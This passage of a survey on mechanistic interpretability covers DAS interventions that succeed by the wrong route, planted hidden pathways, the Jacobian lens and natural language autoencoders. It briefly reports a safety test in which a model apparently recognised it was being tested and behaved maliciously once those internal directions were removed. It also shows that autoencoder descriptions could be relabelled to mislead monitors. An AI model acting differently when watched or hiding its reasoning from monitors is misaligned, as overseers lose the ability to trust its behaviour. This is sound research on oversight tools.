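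*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), is the broadest of the three. It has four tasks: the sentences with two names, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. To locate a variable, an entrant submits a location in the model and a way of dividing the state there into features. The benchmark swaps the features that should carry the variable and checks whether the answer changes as the algorithm predicts. In some of the multiple-choice pairs, the second prompt has different answer symbols or a different order of options, which helps to separate an option's letter from its position and its content.

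DAS performed best. Sparse autoencoder features, which much interpretability work relies on, did no better than the model's individual neurons. The comparison somewhat favours DAS, because DAS trains on the predicted answers that the benchmark scores, whereas sparse autoencoders learn their features without a task. The result is still a good reason not to assume that a feature with a recognisable meaning is the unit the model computes with.

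The benchmark's other track concerns circuits. Since many circuits can reproduce the same behaviour, it doesn't look for a single correct one in ordinary models. It scores a method's circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them, by

faithfulness = (circuit's score − score with everything ablated) / (full model's score − score with everything ablated)

Circuits score well on one summary of these results if they support the expected answer, and on another if they match the full model, including the parts that work against that answer. Mueller and colleagues also trained one model to contain a known circuit so they could check directly whether methods find it.

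*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that entrants improved substantially on the original results for variables by using non-linear functions during training. Given Sutter and colleagues' theorem, such gains could mean that the methods locate variables more accurately, or that they do more of the task themselves. The benchmark partly guards against the second possibility, because its hidden test set for the sentences with two names uses names and objects that don't appear in the public data. Sutter and colleagues' non-linear map failed a test of this kind.

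## Interventions that give the right answer by the wrong route

DAS counts a swap as a success if the model then gives the answer that the algorithm predicts. But a swapped state mixes activations from two runs, and later layers may process the mixture in a way they never process an ordinary prompt. The answer can then match the prediction even though the model normally computes its answers differently.

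This can happen with only two units. Suppose that in a model answering the planet question, the first unit is 1 when the user recommends C and 0 otherwise, but no later layer reads it. The second unit is 0 on every ordinary prompt, but later layers add twice its value to the score for C over B. The user's hint does affect the answer, but only through other parts of the model. A researcher who doesn't know this copies values from a hinted run, where the units are (1, 0), into a plain run, where they are (0, 0).

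| What the researcher swaps | Change in unit 1 | Change in unit 2 | Change in the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Unit 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both units | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| The part along (1, 1)/√2 | +½ | +½ | +1 |
| The part along (1, −1)/√2 | +½ | −½ | −1 |

The two runs differ by (1, 0), and the part of this difference along (1, 1)/√2 is (½, ½). Swapping that part into the plain run raises the second unit by ½, which raises the score by 1, from −0.7 to +0.3. The answer flips from B to C, as it would if this direction carried the hint. Swapping the part along the orthogonal direction lowers the score by 1. In an ordinary hinted run, both changes happen together and cancel in the second unit, which stays at 0.

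### A dormant pathway in GPT-2

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, called this an interpretability illusion. In their terms, unit 1 is causally disconnected, because its value can't affect the output. Unit 2 is dormant, because it could affect the output but doesn't vary between ordinary inputs. A direction that mixes the two uses the variation in the disconnected unit to move the dormant one.

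Their toy network has three units, and only the third carries the signal to the output. For an input x, the units are (x, 0, x), and the output adds them with weights 0, 2 and 1. Swapping in another input's value along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 changes the output by exactly as much as swapping in its value for the third unit, so a researcher can't tell from the output alone which swap follows the network's own route.

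Makelov and colleagues found a real case in GPT-2 small, on the task of completing a sentence with the correct one of two names. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 pass on the position of the repeated name, and later heads use it to select the other name. The feed-forward block of layer 8 sits between these two groups of heads, and earlier work had found that it contributes little. The block turns 3,072 hidden units into 768 output numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden state are disconnected from its output. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for the name's position in these hidden units, and again in the residual stream just after the block. They measured how far each swap lowered the answer score. A fall of more than 100% means that the score changed sign on average.

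| What they swapped | Fall in the score, feed-forward block | Fall in the score, residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole state | −8% | 123.6% |

Swapping only the learned direction in the block removed almost half of the score, but swapping the entire block made the model slightly more confident in the right name. The direction in the residual stream passed both comparisons, with its disconnected part estimated from the three main heads that use the signal. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching the residual stream because everything earlier layers contribute at that position passes through it.

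They also replaced the block's weights with random matrices and found a direction with an even stronger effect. This is good evidence that such directions need not reflect anything the block has learned.

The same pattern appeared for facts in GPT-2 XL. Swapping a feed-forward activation along one direction could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, while swapping the whole activation had a negligible effect. Makelov and colleagues then showed that in layers 20 to 35, a ROME edit is nearly equivalent to an intervention along a single direction. An edit can therefore succeed by activating a dormant pathway in a layer that doesn't store the fact, which would explain why Hase and colleagues found that tracing is a poor predictor of where edits work.

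### The reply from the developers of DAS

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the label "illusion", arguing mainly that the test for it also rejects good explanations. In the three-unit network, both sides agree that the third unit carries the signal. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), splits into a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping along the remainder alone gives only 20% of the original effect, so even this direction would count as illusory under the test.

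That figure depends on leaving the remainder at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues swap everything along the line that the remainder spans, which amounts to rescaling it to length 1, and the effect is then 100%. By this arithmetic, rescaling makes the loss smaller, although Wu and colleagues state that it makes the loss larger. The rescaled test is no more useful here, because it also gives 100% for the illusory direction. The network has a single output, so the remainder points the same way whichever direction we start from. Wu and colleagues are right that the test can fail, but this network is a poor guide to how the test performs on GPT-2's feed-forward block, which has 768 outputs.

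A second argument is geometric. Hidden states vary in directions that depend on the inputs, and these need not be at right angles to the directions that the next weights map to zero. Most faithful directions will therefore also have a disconnected part, so finding such a part is normal and does not indicate a mistake.

They also argue that the same network can have several correct descriptions. If we rotate the toy network's hidden layer so that (1, 1, 0)/√2 becomes a unit, the network computes x − x + x, and the "illusory" direction carries one of the two positive copies of x. We can redescribe the two-unit example in the same way, as one unit that raises the score by 1 when there is a hint and another that lowers it by 1.

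Makelov and colleagues accept this for the toy network but consider it unlikely in real ones. They expect such a direction in any feed-forward layer between two communicating components, and it would be surprising if all those layers contained signals that cancel exactly. In GPT-2, a rotation that made the direction look natural would also have to mix the feed-forward units with the residual stream, even though the two seem to have different functions.

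In the rest of their reply, Wu and colleagues argue that the search found nothing, because the direction in the feed-forward block changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of swaps, while GPT-2 gets 91.6% of these sentences right. They point out that a score can halve without any change in behaviour, for instance when a probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection. Several components usually contribute to one signal, so a component that reliably removes half of the score matters even if it rarely flips the answer by itself. Both sides are right, since the swap has a large influence on the score but is seldom enough to change the answer.

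Wu and colleagues' criticism of the experiment on facts is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction only has to make the model return the other prompt's answer, and it would probably not work for any other fact. The name experiment doesn't have this problem, since its test sentences used new names, objects and templates. Wu and colleagues also object to the plots of how widely activations vary along the disconnected and dormant parts, because the plots are only correlational evidence.

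When Wu and colleagues ran DAS on the name task themselves, they got an IIA of 70% in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% in the feed-forward block, so the two groups agree about the measurements. Atticus Geiger co-wrote both their reply and the conference version of the original paper, by Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), which kept "illusion" in its title. The groups disagree about whether a well-documented case would be a mistake or, as Wu and colleagues see it, an interesting discovery about latent causal structure. This disagreement matters less than it seems for explaining why the model answered C, because the hint's net influence through these units is zero on either description of the two-unit example.

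### When a part does more than the whole

In the two-unit example, a part of the state has a larger effect than the whole state. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, show that this is very common and explain when it happens. Let Δ be the difference between the source state and the base state, and g the gradient of the answer score. For a direction d of length 1,

effect of swapping along d ≈ (g·d)(d·Δ)

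This is a first-order result, which treats the later layers as linear between the two states. The effects for a full set of perpendicular directions add up to g·Δ, the effect of patching the whole state. In the two-unit example, g is (0, 2) and Δ is (1, 0), and the sum is 1 − 1 = 0. Patching one direction can therefore have a larger effect than patching the whole state only if the rest of the state moves the score in the opposite direction.

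This doesn't require a dormant unit. Suppose later layers read both units with weight 1, so that g is (1, 1). Swapping the whole state now raises the score by 1, but swapping along the best direction raises it by 1.21, and the orthogonal direction lowers it by 0.21. For a single pair of runs, the largest possible effect is

½(g·Δ + |g||Δ|)

where the bars stand for length, and the direction that achieves it lies halfway between g and Δ. In the original example this gives ½(0 + 2) = 1, so (1, 1)/√2 is the best direction available. DAS normally trains with a loss that keeps rewarding a more confident answer, which pushes it towards this halfway direction whether or not that direction isolates the variable.

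Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this on fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. They began with the final state at the last position, where whole-state patching must reproduce the full influence of the changed prompt. DAS with its usual loss exceeded that influence in 1,103 of 1,168 model-task combinations. Its median effect was between 1.64 and 3.00 times the full influence, depending on the model. The geometry predicts excesses of about this size. In tasks with two possible answers, the median angle between the gradient and the average change in the state was 79.7°, which allows a maximum effect of about 3.3 times the full influence.

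They then changed only the loss, so that it penalised any departure from the true influence. Starting from the same initial directions, DAS now ended up a median of 3.0% away from that influence. This is the most convincing part of the study. The network was unchanged, so most of the excess must have come from the training objective.

Tanyel and Ayvaz compared DAS with whole-state patching earlier in the network, at 18,221 combinations of layer and sentence region in the six smallest models. DAS had a significantly larger effect at 16,489 of them. In one prompt, a film review containing "I cherished it", swapping the whole state at the verb in layer 10 of Qwen2.5-0.5B produced 9% of the full influence, while swapping along the direction DAS learned produced 86%. Most of that effect disappeared when they held the later attention weights at their values from the unpatched run. Swapping along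 the learned direction had evidently made the last position attend more to the verb, which swapping the whole state did not do.

DAS had an effect at 4,300 locations where patching the whole state had no significant positive effect. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 4% of the full influence, but a map of DAS results would mark these locations as places where the model uses the variable.

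This changes how some published comparisons should be interpreted. DAS typically scored two to three times as high as whole-state patching on CausalGym, which had seemed to show that DAS located variables better. Another study reported a sentiment direction that recovered 109.8% of a score at a site where whole-state patching recovers exactly 100%. Tanyel and Ayvaz reran that study's code and got 114.7%, but the uncertainty ran from 85.0% to 137.4%, so this excess may be noise.

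They propose a check for anyone who reports a learned effect:

1. Measure the effect of whole-state patching at the same place, both alone and as an addition to patching one other region of the same layer. Use whichever is larger.
2. Divide the learned effect by this figure. Attribute any excess to the direction that the training objective chose, and don't count it as stronger evidence about the place.
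3. If the effect of whole-state patching is not clearly above zero, don't take the learned effect as evidence that the model uses this place.

They also recommend repeating the measurement with attention frozen. The whole procedure takes at most five patched runs per pair of prompts.

The direction that Makelov and colleagues found in the feed-forward block fails this check at step 3. Their direction in the residual stream also has a larger effect than the whole state, with a fall of 140.7% against 123.6%, even though they confirmed in several other ways that the model uses it. So an effect larger than the whole state's is inflated, but the model may still use the direction.

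Whole-state patching can also miss a place that the model uses, because it measures only the net effect. If opposing effects cancel within a state, or an AND gate requires a second unit elsewhere, a researcher following step 3 will wrongly ignore that state. Adding one other region of the layer in step 1 helps if the gate spans two regions, but not if it spans three.

### States that no prompt produces

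The swap along (1, 1)/√2 gives the two units the values (½, ½), which are outside the model's natural distribution because ordinary prompts only produce (0, 0) and (1, 0). Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) argue in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* that interventions routinely take models outside their natural distribution. For example, if a model's states fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin, taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and therefore outside the disc. They prove that enough swaps of this kind will leave a region of any shape except a box with its sides along the axes.

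They also observed this divergence in practice with DAS, sparse autoencoder reconstructions and mean-difference patching, which adds the difference between two groups' average states. Whether the divergence matters depends on how the later layers process the unusual state.

An unusual internal state is harmless if its difference from normal states doesn't affect later layers. For example, setting unit 1 to 7 would be very unusual but would have no effect on anything that follows. A state can also be harmless if later layers respond only to the sign of some quantity and the swap changes its size but not its sign.

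An unusual state produced by an intervention is pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on ordinary inputs. Grant and colleagues construct a network that answers A when any of three later units is active. On ordinary inputs, the first or second unit is active for class A, and none is active for class B. Adding the difference between the class averages to one of the two B states activates only the third unit. The answer changes to A, as the experimenter intended, but through a unit that no ordinary input activates.

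The damage may also show up only in some contexts. In an extended version of this network, the patched state gives answer A in one context and a third answer in another, although ordinary states don't give that third answer in either context. Testing the intervention only in the first context would not reveal the damage.

Grant and colleagues stress that whether divergence is harmful depends on the claim being made, since a hidden pathway that works reliably is a problem for explaining the model's usual behaviour but not for controlling it. As a partial remedy, they added a term to DAS training that keeps each patched state close to the average of natural states with the same variable values. In a 7-billion-parameter model, giving this term a small weight reduced divergence without lowering IIA. However, the term also reduces harmless divergence, and they had no general method for telling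 harmless from harmful divergence.

### Planting wrong routes on purpose

Testing such a method requires interventions that are known to give the right answer by the wrong route. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, created them by adding hidden pathways to four real language models: GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. The tasks were choosing "is" or "are" to agree with a subject and choosing "he" or "she" to match a person.

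Each planted unit computes a weighted sum of the state at a later layer and outputs zero unless the sum passes a threshold. Liu and Chen set the threshold slightly above the highest value that any prompt in their benchmark produces. The pathway therefore never affects an ordinary run on the benchmark, but an intervention that pushes the state further than usual can activate it and change the answer. To test whether a successful intervention depended on the pathway, they reran it with the planted units switched off. If the answer flipped back, the intervention had worked through the planted pathway.

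They planted four kinds of pathway. The first consists of new units that are normally inactive. The second drives one existing neuron, and the third spreads its effect over 64 existing neurons. These three each push at least one neuron outside its usual range. The fourth spreads its effect over 128 neurons and keeps each within its usual range, so only their combination is abnormal.

Across 928 configurations and about 1.4 million interventions, distance from natural states did not work as a warning that an intervention had succeeded by the wrong route. On the gender task, its AUROC for detecting wrong-route successes was between 0.21 and 0.46. Scores below 0.5 mean that these successes were usually closer to natural states than the genuine ones were. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway can change the answer after a small, typical-looking change to the state, whereas a genuine success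 often needs a larger one.

Their own test looks at the later layers instead:

1. For each later feed-forward neuron, record the range of values it takes on ordinary prompts that lead to the same answer, leaving out the most extreme 0.1% at each end.
2. Repeat the intervention, but clamp every one of these neurons to its recorded range, layer by layer.
3. Measure how much of the answer score disappears, as a share of the typical score on ordinary prompts.

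Suppose that a later neuron reads unit 2 in the two-unit example. On ordinary prompts that neuron's value never changes, so its range is a single value. The swap along (1, 1)/√2 changes the neuron's value, the clamp restores it, and the extra 1 on the score disappears. The clamp would not affect a genuine success, because the neurons it relies on would already be within their ranges. It also would not affect a harmless change to unit 1, because that change never reaches a later neuron.

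The table gives the AUROC for finding wrong-route successes among all successes, across both tasks and all four models.

| Method | Pathways that push a neuron out of range | Pathways that stay within range |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest natural state | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Clamping | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| Clamping after projection | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

The high scores for clamping in the first column are expected, because these pathways do exactly what the test is designed to detect, and Liu and Chen treat them as a sanity check. Pathways that stay within range are harder to detect. On these, clamping scored 0.94 for GPT-2 on agreement, but no more than 0.70 for any of the three larger models. Projecting the later activations onto nearby natural ones before clamping can detect some unusual combinations. This raised the scores to between 0.73 and 0.85 in most of the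 larger models' tests, but the score for Qwen2.5-7B on the gender task stayed at chance.

The exact figures may not be very stable. When Liu and Chen reran one GPT-2 configuration on different hardware, several AUROCs changed by up to 0.21.

### How often DAS takes the wrong route

DAS tends to find a hidden pathway when one is available. On the gender task, Liu and Chen trained DAS on models with pathways that push neurons out of range, and 81% to 100% of its successes depended mainly on those pathways. On the agreement task, the share was at most 7% in GPT-2 but 47% to 76% in Qwen2.5-7B. A high IIA in such a model would be very weak evidence about how the model normally chooses its answer.

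In GPT-2, penalising unusual activity in the later layers during training largely prevented wrong-route successes on the gender task. Their share fell from nearly all to under 5%, and DAS still succeeded 87% to 89% of the time. The penalty didn't help when DAS was barred from the directions that carry the genuine signal. DAS then succeeded less often, but at least 92% of its remaining successes still depended on the planted pathways.

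The planted pathways show that an intervention can succeed by the wrong route, but not how often this happens in unaltered models. Liu and Chen therefore also ran the clamping test on the original models, flagging a success if clamping removed more than a typical answer score. They flagged at most 0.8% of successes in any model and task for ordinary patching, mean-difference patching and standard DAS.

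Liu and Chen then prevented DAS from using the direction it would normally choose and the directions in which the states vary most. In Pythia-6.9B, with one of these high-variance directions excluded, the restricted DAS still succeeded on 24% to 33% of attempts, depending on the task, and none of its 2,232 successes was flagged. The most likely explanation is that the genuine signal extends over more directions than they excluded.

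In Qwen2.5-7B, by contrast, about 30% of the successes on agreement were flagged: 49 of 154 with one main direction excluded and 47 of 155 with four excluded. On gender, 12% to 14% were flagged. All the flagged cases involved interventions at the final token and relied on normally active neurons that had gone outside their usual range. Restricted DAS succeeded on only 6% of agreement attempts, so the flagged agreement cases are about 2% of those attempts. The flagged cases are only candidates for a wrong route, because nobody knows Qwen's natural route and later layers may also compensate for the clamp.

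A low count in the other models doesn't rule out wrong-route successes. On the planted pathways, the same threshold caught 80% to 94% of the wrong-route successes that pushed neurons out of range, but at most 2.6% of those that kept neurons within range. The test also covers only feed-forward neurons at the final position. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that much of the excess effect of DAS runs through attention, which the clamp doesn't directly control.

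### Networks whose circuit is known

Other tests use networks whose whole circuit is known in advance. A compiler can translate a short program into transformer weights. Semi-synthetic models are instead trained under constraints that make them follow a chosen circuit. In these networks, as in the one Mueller and colleagues trained for their benchmark, a researcher can check whether a method finds the true circuit, misses part of it or adds something that doesn't belong.

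Liu and Chen know which successes depend on the pathways they planted, but not how GPT-2 or Qwen normally solves the task. An intervention that still succeeds with the planted units off may depend on a hidden pathway that nobody planted. But the rest of the model is an ordinary language model, with redundancy and spare directions that a purpose-built network may lack.

That difference affects which detectors look good. Liu and Chen first tried the same methods on a small artificial network that sorts inputs into ten classes. On that network, clamping identified wrong-route successes with an AUROC of 0.94. A distance measure that allows for how much states normally vary in each direction reached 0.75, and distance to the nearest natural state reached 0.59. In Qwen2.5-7B, the first distance measure scored between 0.28 and 0.50, and the second between 0.20 and 0.32. Anyone who had chosen a detector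 based on the small network might therefore have used one that did worse than chance on the real model.

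## Readouts that describe a hidden state in words

A researcher using a probe has to decide in advance what to look for, and patching requires a second prompt that differs in the right way. Someone without a hypothesis would rather read the hidden state directly. Several methods now turn a hidden state into a list of words or a paragraph of English, but the results are easy to over-interpret because they look like explanations. Their meaning depends on how the method produces them.

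### The logit lens

The logit lens takes a hidden state from a middle layer and applies the rescaling and unembedding that the model normally applies to the final state. It then lists the tokens with the highest scores. Because each layer adds its output to the residual stream, these are the tokens the model would score highest if the remaining layers added nothing.

If the list for the planet question starts with "C" at layer 20, the state at that layer already favours C. But the remaining layers add to that state and could still change the answer back to B. The method also works only where a layer stores information along the directions that the unembedding reads. This is roughly true near the end of a model but often false in early layers, where the lists tend to be meaningless.

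A variant called the tuned lens corrects for this by fitting a linear map for each layer so that the readout matches the model's eventual output. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found that the tuned lens tends to show the answer while the model is still working out an intermediate step. This makes it useful for predicting an answer, but not for finding out how the model reached it.

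### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues built a lens from effects instead. Suppose someone changes a state h at layer ℓ and token position t very slightly. The final state at a later position t′ then changes too, and the Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives that gives the size of that change. They averaged this matrix over starting positions t, over all positions t′ from there on, and over 1,000 texts:

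J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

To read a state, they multiply it by this average and apply the output step:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h))

Here norm is the rescaling step and W_U is the unembedding. If J_ℓ is the identity matrix, which leaves every state unchanged, the formula reduces to the logit lens.

The words near the top of the list are therefore those that this state would tend to make the model write, now or later, on average across many contexts. This is closer to causation than a probe's output is, because a derivative measures an effect. But that effect is averaged over other prompts and may differ on this one. For example, one unit might have the value 1 in the planet question, while its effect on the score for "Saturn" varies with the context.

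| Effect of the unit on the score for "Saturn" | Average effect | Effect in the planet question |
|---|---|---|
| +2 in a tenth of contexts, 0 in the others, including this one | +0.2 | 0 |
| −1 in half of contexts, +1 in the other half, including this one | 0 | +1 |

In the first row, the unit pushes "Saturn" up the list but has no effect on this answer. In the second, it raises the score by 1 in this run but adds nothing to the readout. The derivative for this prompt would show the unit's influence in both cases, but not whether the answer depended on the unit.

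The lens is also limited to listing single tokens, and its lists are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model's layers.

### Swapping an unspoken step

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether a model uses the words in the list by intervening on them. Completing the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" requires identifying the animal as a spider, and "spider" appears in the lens at intermediate layers. Each word has its own direction in the state. They measured how much of the "spider" and "ant" directions the state contained, then swapped the two amounts at every token position and left the rest of the state unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

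On 50 such two-step questions, swapping in a random concept of the same kind made the predicted answer the model's top choice 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. A single swap could also change the answers to several questions. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, language and continent to match. Over 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words, such swaps worked 40% of the time, or 53% at double strength. Most failures involved concepts that were only weakly present in the lens before the swap.

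Swaps of the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swaps of the answer, as expected if the model computes the intermediate concept first. For "the capital of the country that makes champagne", that would mean computing France and then Paris. If the model instead combined general associations with France and with capital cities to reach Paris directly, swapping the "France" direction might change the answer only because that direction overlaps with the "Paris" direction. The two swaps should then take effect at about the same depth.

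Two other results are hard to explain without intermediate steps. Opus 4.5 correctly completed "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" with 49. In the lens, 21 reached the top rank about 71% of the way through the layers, 42 followed about eight percentage points later, and 49 came last. Activation patching confirmed that order. In a rhyming couplet, swapping the planned rhyme "fight" for "light" changed the ending from "coming fight" to "morning light". The swap also changed the word before the rhyme, so it did more than make the model more likely to write "light".

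Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether the lens finds the part of a representation that matters. They built a probe for each unspoken concept from differences between average states. They then split each probe's direction into a combination of 25 lens directions and a remainder. The combination explained only 10% to 15% of the direction's variance.

| Part of the probe's direction swapped | Answers changed as predicted (90 prompts) |
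|---|---|
| Lens part | 61% |
| Remainder | 28% |
| Remainder, with the lens part held at its original value | 6% |

Most of what the probe measured therefore had little effect on the answer by itself, but the lens had isolated a small part that did affect it.

### Words in the lens that the model does not use

A word can appear in the lens without affecting the model's task. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the model's hidden state. When they asked it to name the language, it answered French, and when they asked for a famous author in that language, it answered Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Across eight passages, the language's name appeared in the lens about equally often in every task, including those where swapping it made almost no difference.

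The opposite also happened when the model continued a text with lines of fixed width. It broke the lines in roughly the right place, although no numbers appeared in the lens. When the model was asked how many characters a line contained, it answered 46, and numbers did appear. Replacing the forties with the sixties changed the answer to 65. The model evidently represents the line length in both cases, but in a form that the lens detects only when the question calls for it. For the planet question, whether "hint" appears in the lens therefore would not show what the hint did.

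Interventions on longer, sampled responses are harder to interpret. In one safety test, removing directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional" from a model's hidden states led to malicious behaviour that it had not otherwise shown. The model may have avoided this behaviour before because it silently recognised the test. But removing these directions also makes the model less likely to write the words, and writing a sentence such as "this looks fake" affects the rest of the response. Banning the same words from the output without changing the hidden states would help distinguish the two explanations.

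### What the average measures

Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, gave a mathematical account of the lens. If hidden states follow a normal distribution, the average derivative equals the slope of the best linear regression. For a single number h and a later output f(h),

average of f′(h) = Cov(f(h), h) / Var(h)

With f(h) = h³ and a standard normal h, the average derivative and the slope are both 3. If h is instead 0 or 1 with equal probability, the average derivative is 1.5 and the slope is 1.

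Even if the states are normally distributed, the lens has an advantage over a regression, which measures correlation and requires no intervention. The proof treats the later output as a function of one state alone, but in a real run the output also depends on states at other positions, which tend to correlate with this one. A regression on this state would pick up some of their effects, whereas the Jacobian holds them fixed.

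In Qwen3-8B, Yan and colleagues found that the errors from curvature and from non-normal states were both larger in earlier layers, which helps explain the noisy lists there. They also found that a small share of position pairs accounts for most of the effect that the lens averages. Many of these pairs link a position to itself or to a close neighbour, so the lens is biased towards words the model is about to write. If "Saturn" tops the list just before the model writes it, the lens may be showing only the next word, not a decision. Han and colleagues' control detects this confusion.

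The Jacobian lens doesn't work equally well in every model. In an independent test, the logit lens ranked the model's own next token higher than the Jacobian lens did at all 11 layers of GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 layers of GPT-2 medium. The Jacobian lens also did worse on tokens up to five places ahead, a task closer to its purpose. Too little data probably doesn't explain the result. The test fitted the lens on at most 150 texts, but other researchers reproduced several of the original findings in Qwen 3.6 27B with only 25. GPT-2 is much smaller than Qwen, and the logit lens suits it unusually well. Neither measure tests how well a lens finds steps the model doesn't write out, so the result is weak evidence against the swaps in Claude, though it is a good reason to check the lens on each new model.

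### Natural language autoencoders

A list of single tokens can't express a thought such as "the user recommends C but is probably wrong". In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two models to produce whole descriptions. The verbalizer is a copy of the model under study that receives a hidden state in place of one token's vector and writes a short text about it. The reconstructor, another copy cut off at the layer the state came from, is trained to rebuild the state from that text alone.

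Training makes the rebuilt state ĥ as close as possible to the original h. The usual score is the share of variance explained:

1 − (average of |h − ĥ|²) / (average of |h − h̄|²)

where h̄ is the average state. Always guessing the average gives 0 and perfect rebuilding gives 1. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

This objective doesn't require the descriptions to be readable English. They are readable because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both models on Claude-written summaries of the text leading up to each state, then penalised the verbalizer for drifting too far from that starting point. A good score means only that the reconstructor could use the words to rebuild most of the state.

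Researchers tested whether the descriptions relate to behaviour by editing them. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet about a carrot, and the description at the end of the first line suggested that it planned to rhyme with "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, edited related words, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. Adding the difference between the two rebuilt states to the model's own state produced the new rhyme about 50% of the time.

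That vector might simply have promoted the word "mouse". A second experiment is more informative because neither of the words swapped in the description was a possible answer. The model's instructions indicated a reward for even numbers, and it gave even numbers almost every time, although the user had asked for an odd one. Changing "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description produced a vector that made odd answers more common than a random vector did.

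Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, accept that the state affects the choice but not that the experiment reveals a belief about rewards. The vector carries the content of the edit, so the model may respond as if its prompt had stated that even numbers bring a penalty. The reconstructor might also turn "penalised" into an effective steering vector even if the original description was inaccurate. Making the same edit in a description of an unrelated state would be a useful control.

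### False claims in good descriptions

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions contain many false claims about the prompt, such as quotations that appear nowhere in it. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even as the rebuilt states improved. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than specific details, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading the descriptions for themes and confirming any hypothesis by another method.

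Šekrst and Geld argue that scoring a description by how well the state can be rebuilt from it rewards identifying the state, not explaining it. They imagine a description that lists the apologetic words a state responds to, such as "sorry", and then claims that the model is choosing to break bad news gently. The list alone may be enough to rebuild the state. If so, deleting the claim about bad news, or replacing it with a false account of the state's purpose, might hardly change the score.

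They compare this with a well-known experiment on the capital of the state that contains Dallas. "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both refer to Texas, but only the first shows how the model got from Dallas to Austin. Replacing the model's representation of Texas with one of California changed its answer to Sacramento. This replacement tested how the hidden state affected the answer, which rebuilding the hidden state from either phrase would not do.

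An experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues fits this argument. Deleting a true claim from a description made the rebuilt state less accurate than deleting a false one did, but false claims related to the topic helped more than unrelated ones. A claim seems to improve the reconstruction just by being near the right topic. However, these trends were noisy, and all the claims were about the prompt, so nobody has tested this for claims about what the model was doing. Šekrst and Geld have shown what the score does not guarantee, but it is still unknown how often descriptions of a model's reasoning are wrong.

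### Why no rebuilding score can certify a description

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, turned a similar point into a proof. Let V be the verbalizer and R the reconstructor. Take any relabelling σ that replaces each possible text with another, never giving two texts the same replacement, so that the inverse σ⁻¹ can undo it. Now build a new pair. The new verbalizer writes σ(z) wherever the old one wrote z, and the new reconstructor undoes the relabelling before it reads. The whole process is

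(R ∘ σ⁻¹) ∘ (σ ∘ V) = R ∘ V

where ∘ means "applied after". Every state goes in and comes out exactly as before, so any score that depends only on this process is unchanged.

But σ could swap "the hint changed the answer" with "the hint made no difference". Someone who took the new descriptions literally would then believe the opposite of what the old ones said, yet both pairs would have the same rebuilding score. Denamganaï also proved that relabelling the text has the same effect on a reader's success as relabelling the reader's interpretation. What a reader learns therefore depends on whether they share the verbalizer's conventions, and the rebuilding score can't measure that.

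The proof does not show that trained autoencoders use misleading conventions, and training on English summaries discourages such conventions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of a hidden code, since paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French made the rebuilt states only slightly worse. Descriptions in plain English can still be false, however. Denamganaï cites an experiment in which researchers started one autoencoder off with implausible descriptions. It eventually explained 68% of the variance, compared with 70% for a standard autoencoder, but judges found only 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6% for the standard one.

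### Picking the true account from a line-up

Denamganaï then measured what a reader can learn from the descriptions. A language model wrote short, true accounts of real user conversations, then wrote up to eight false alternatives to each by changing one or two claims, such as replacing "trademark" with "copyright". Another language model, acting as judge, tried to pick the true account using only the autoencoder's description of one hidden state near the end of the conversation. In an easier version, the alternatives were true accounts of other conversations.

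The score is the share of rivals that rank below the true account, so guessing gives 0.5. Because a judge might spot altered accounts from their wording, Denamganaï repeated the test with a description from the wrong conversation and called the result the floor. The gain is the share of the distance from the floor to a perfect score that the right evidence covers:

gain = (score − floor) / (1 − floor)

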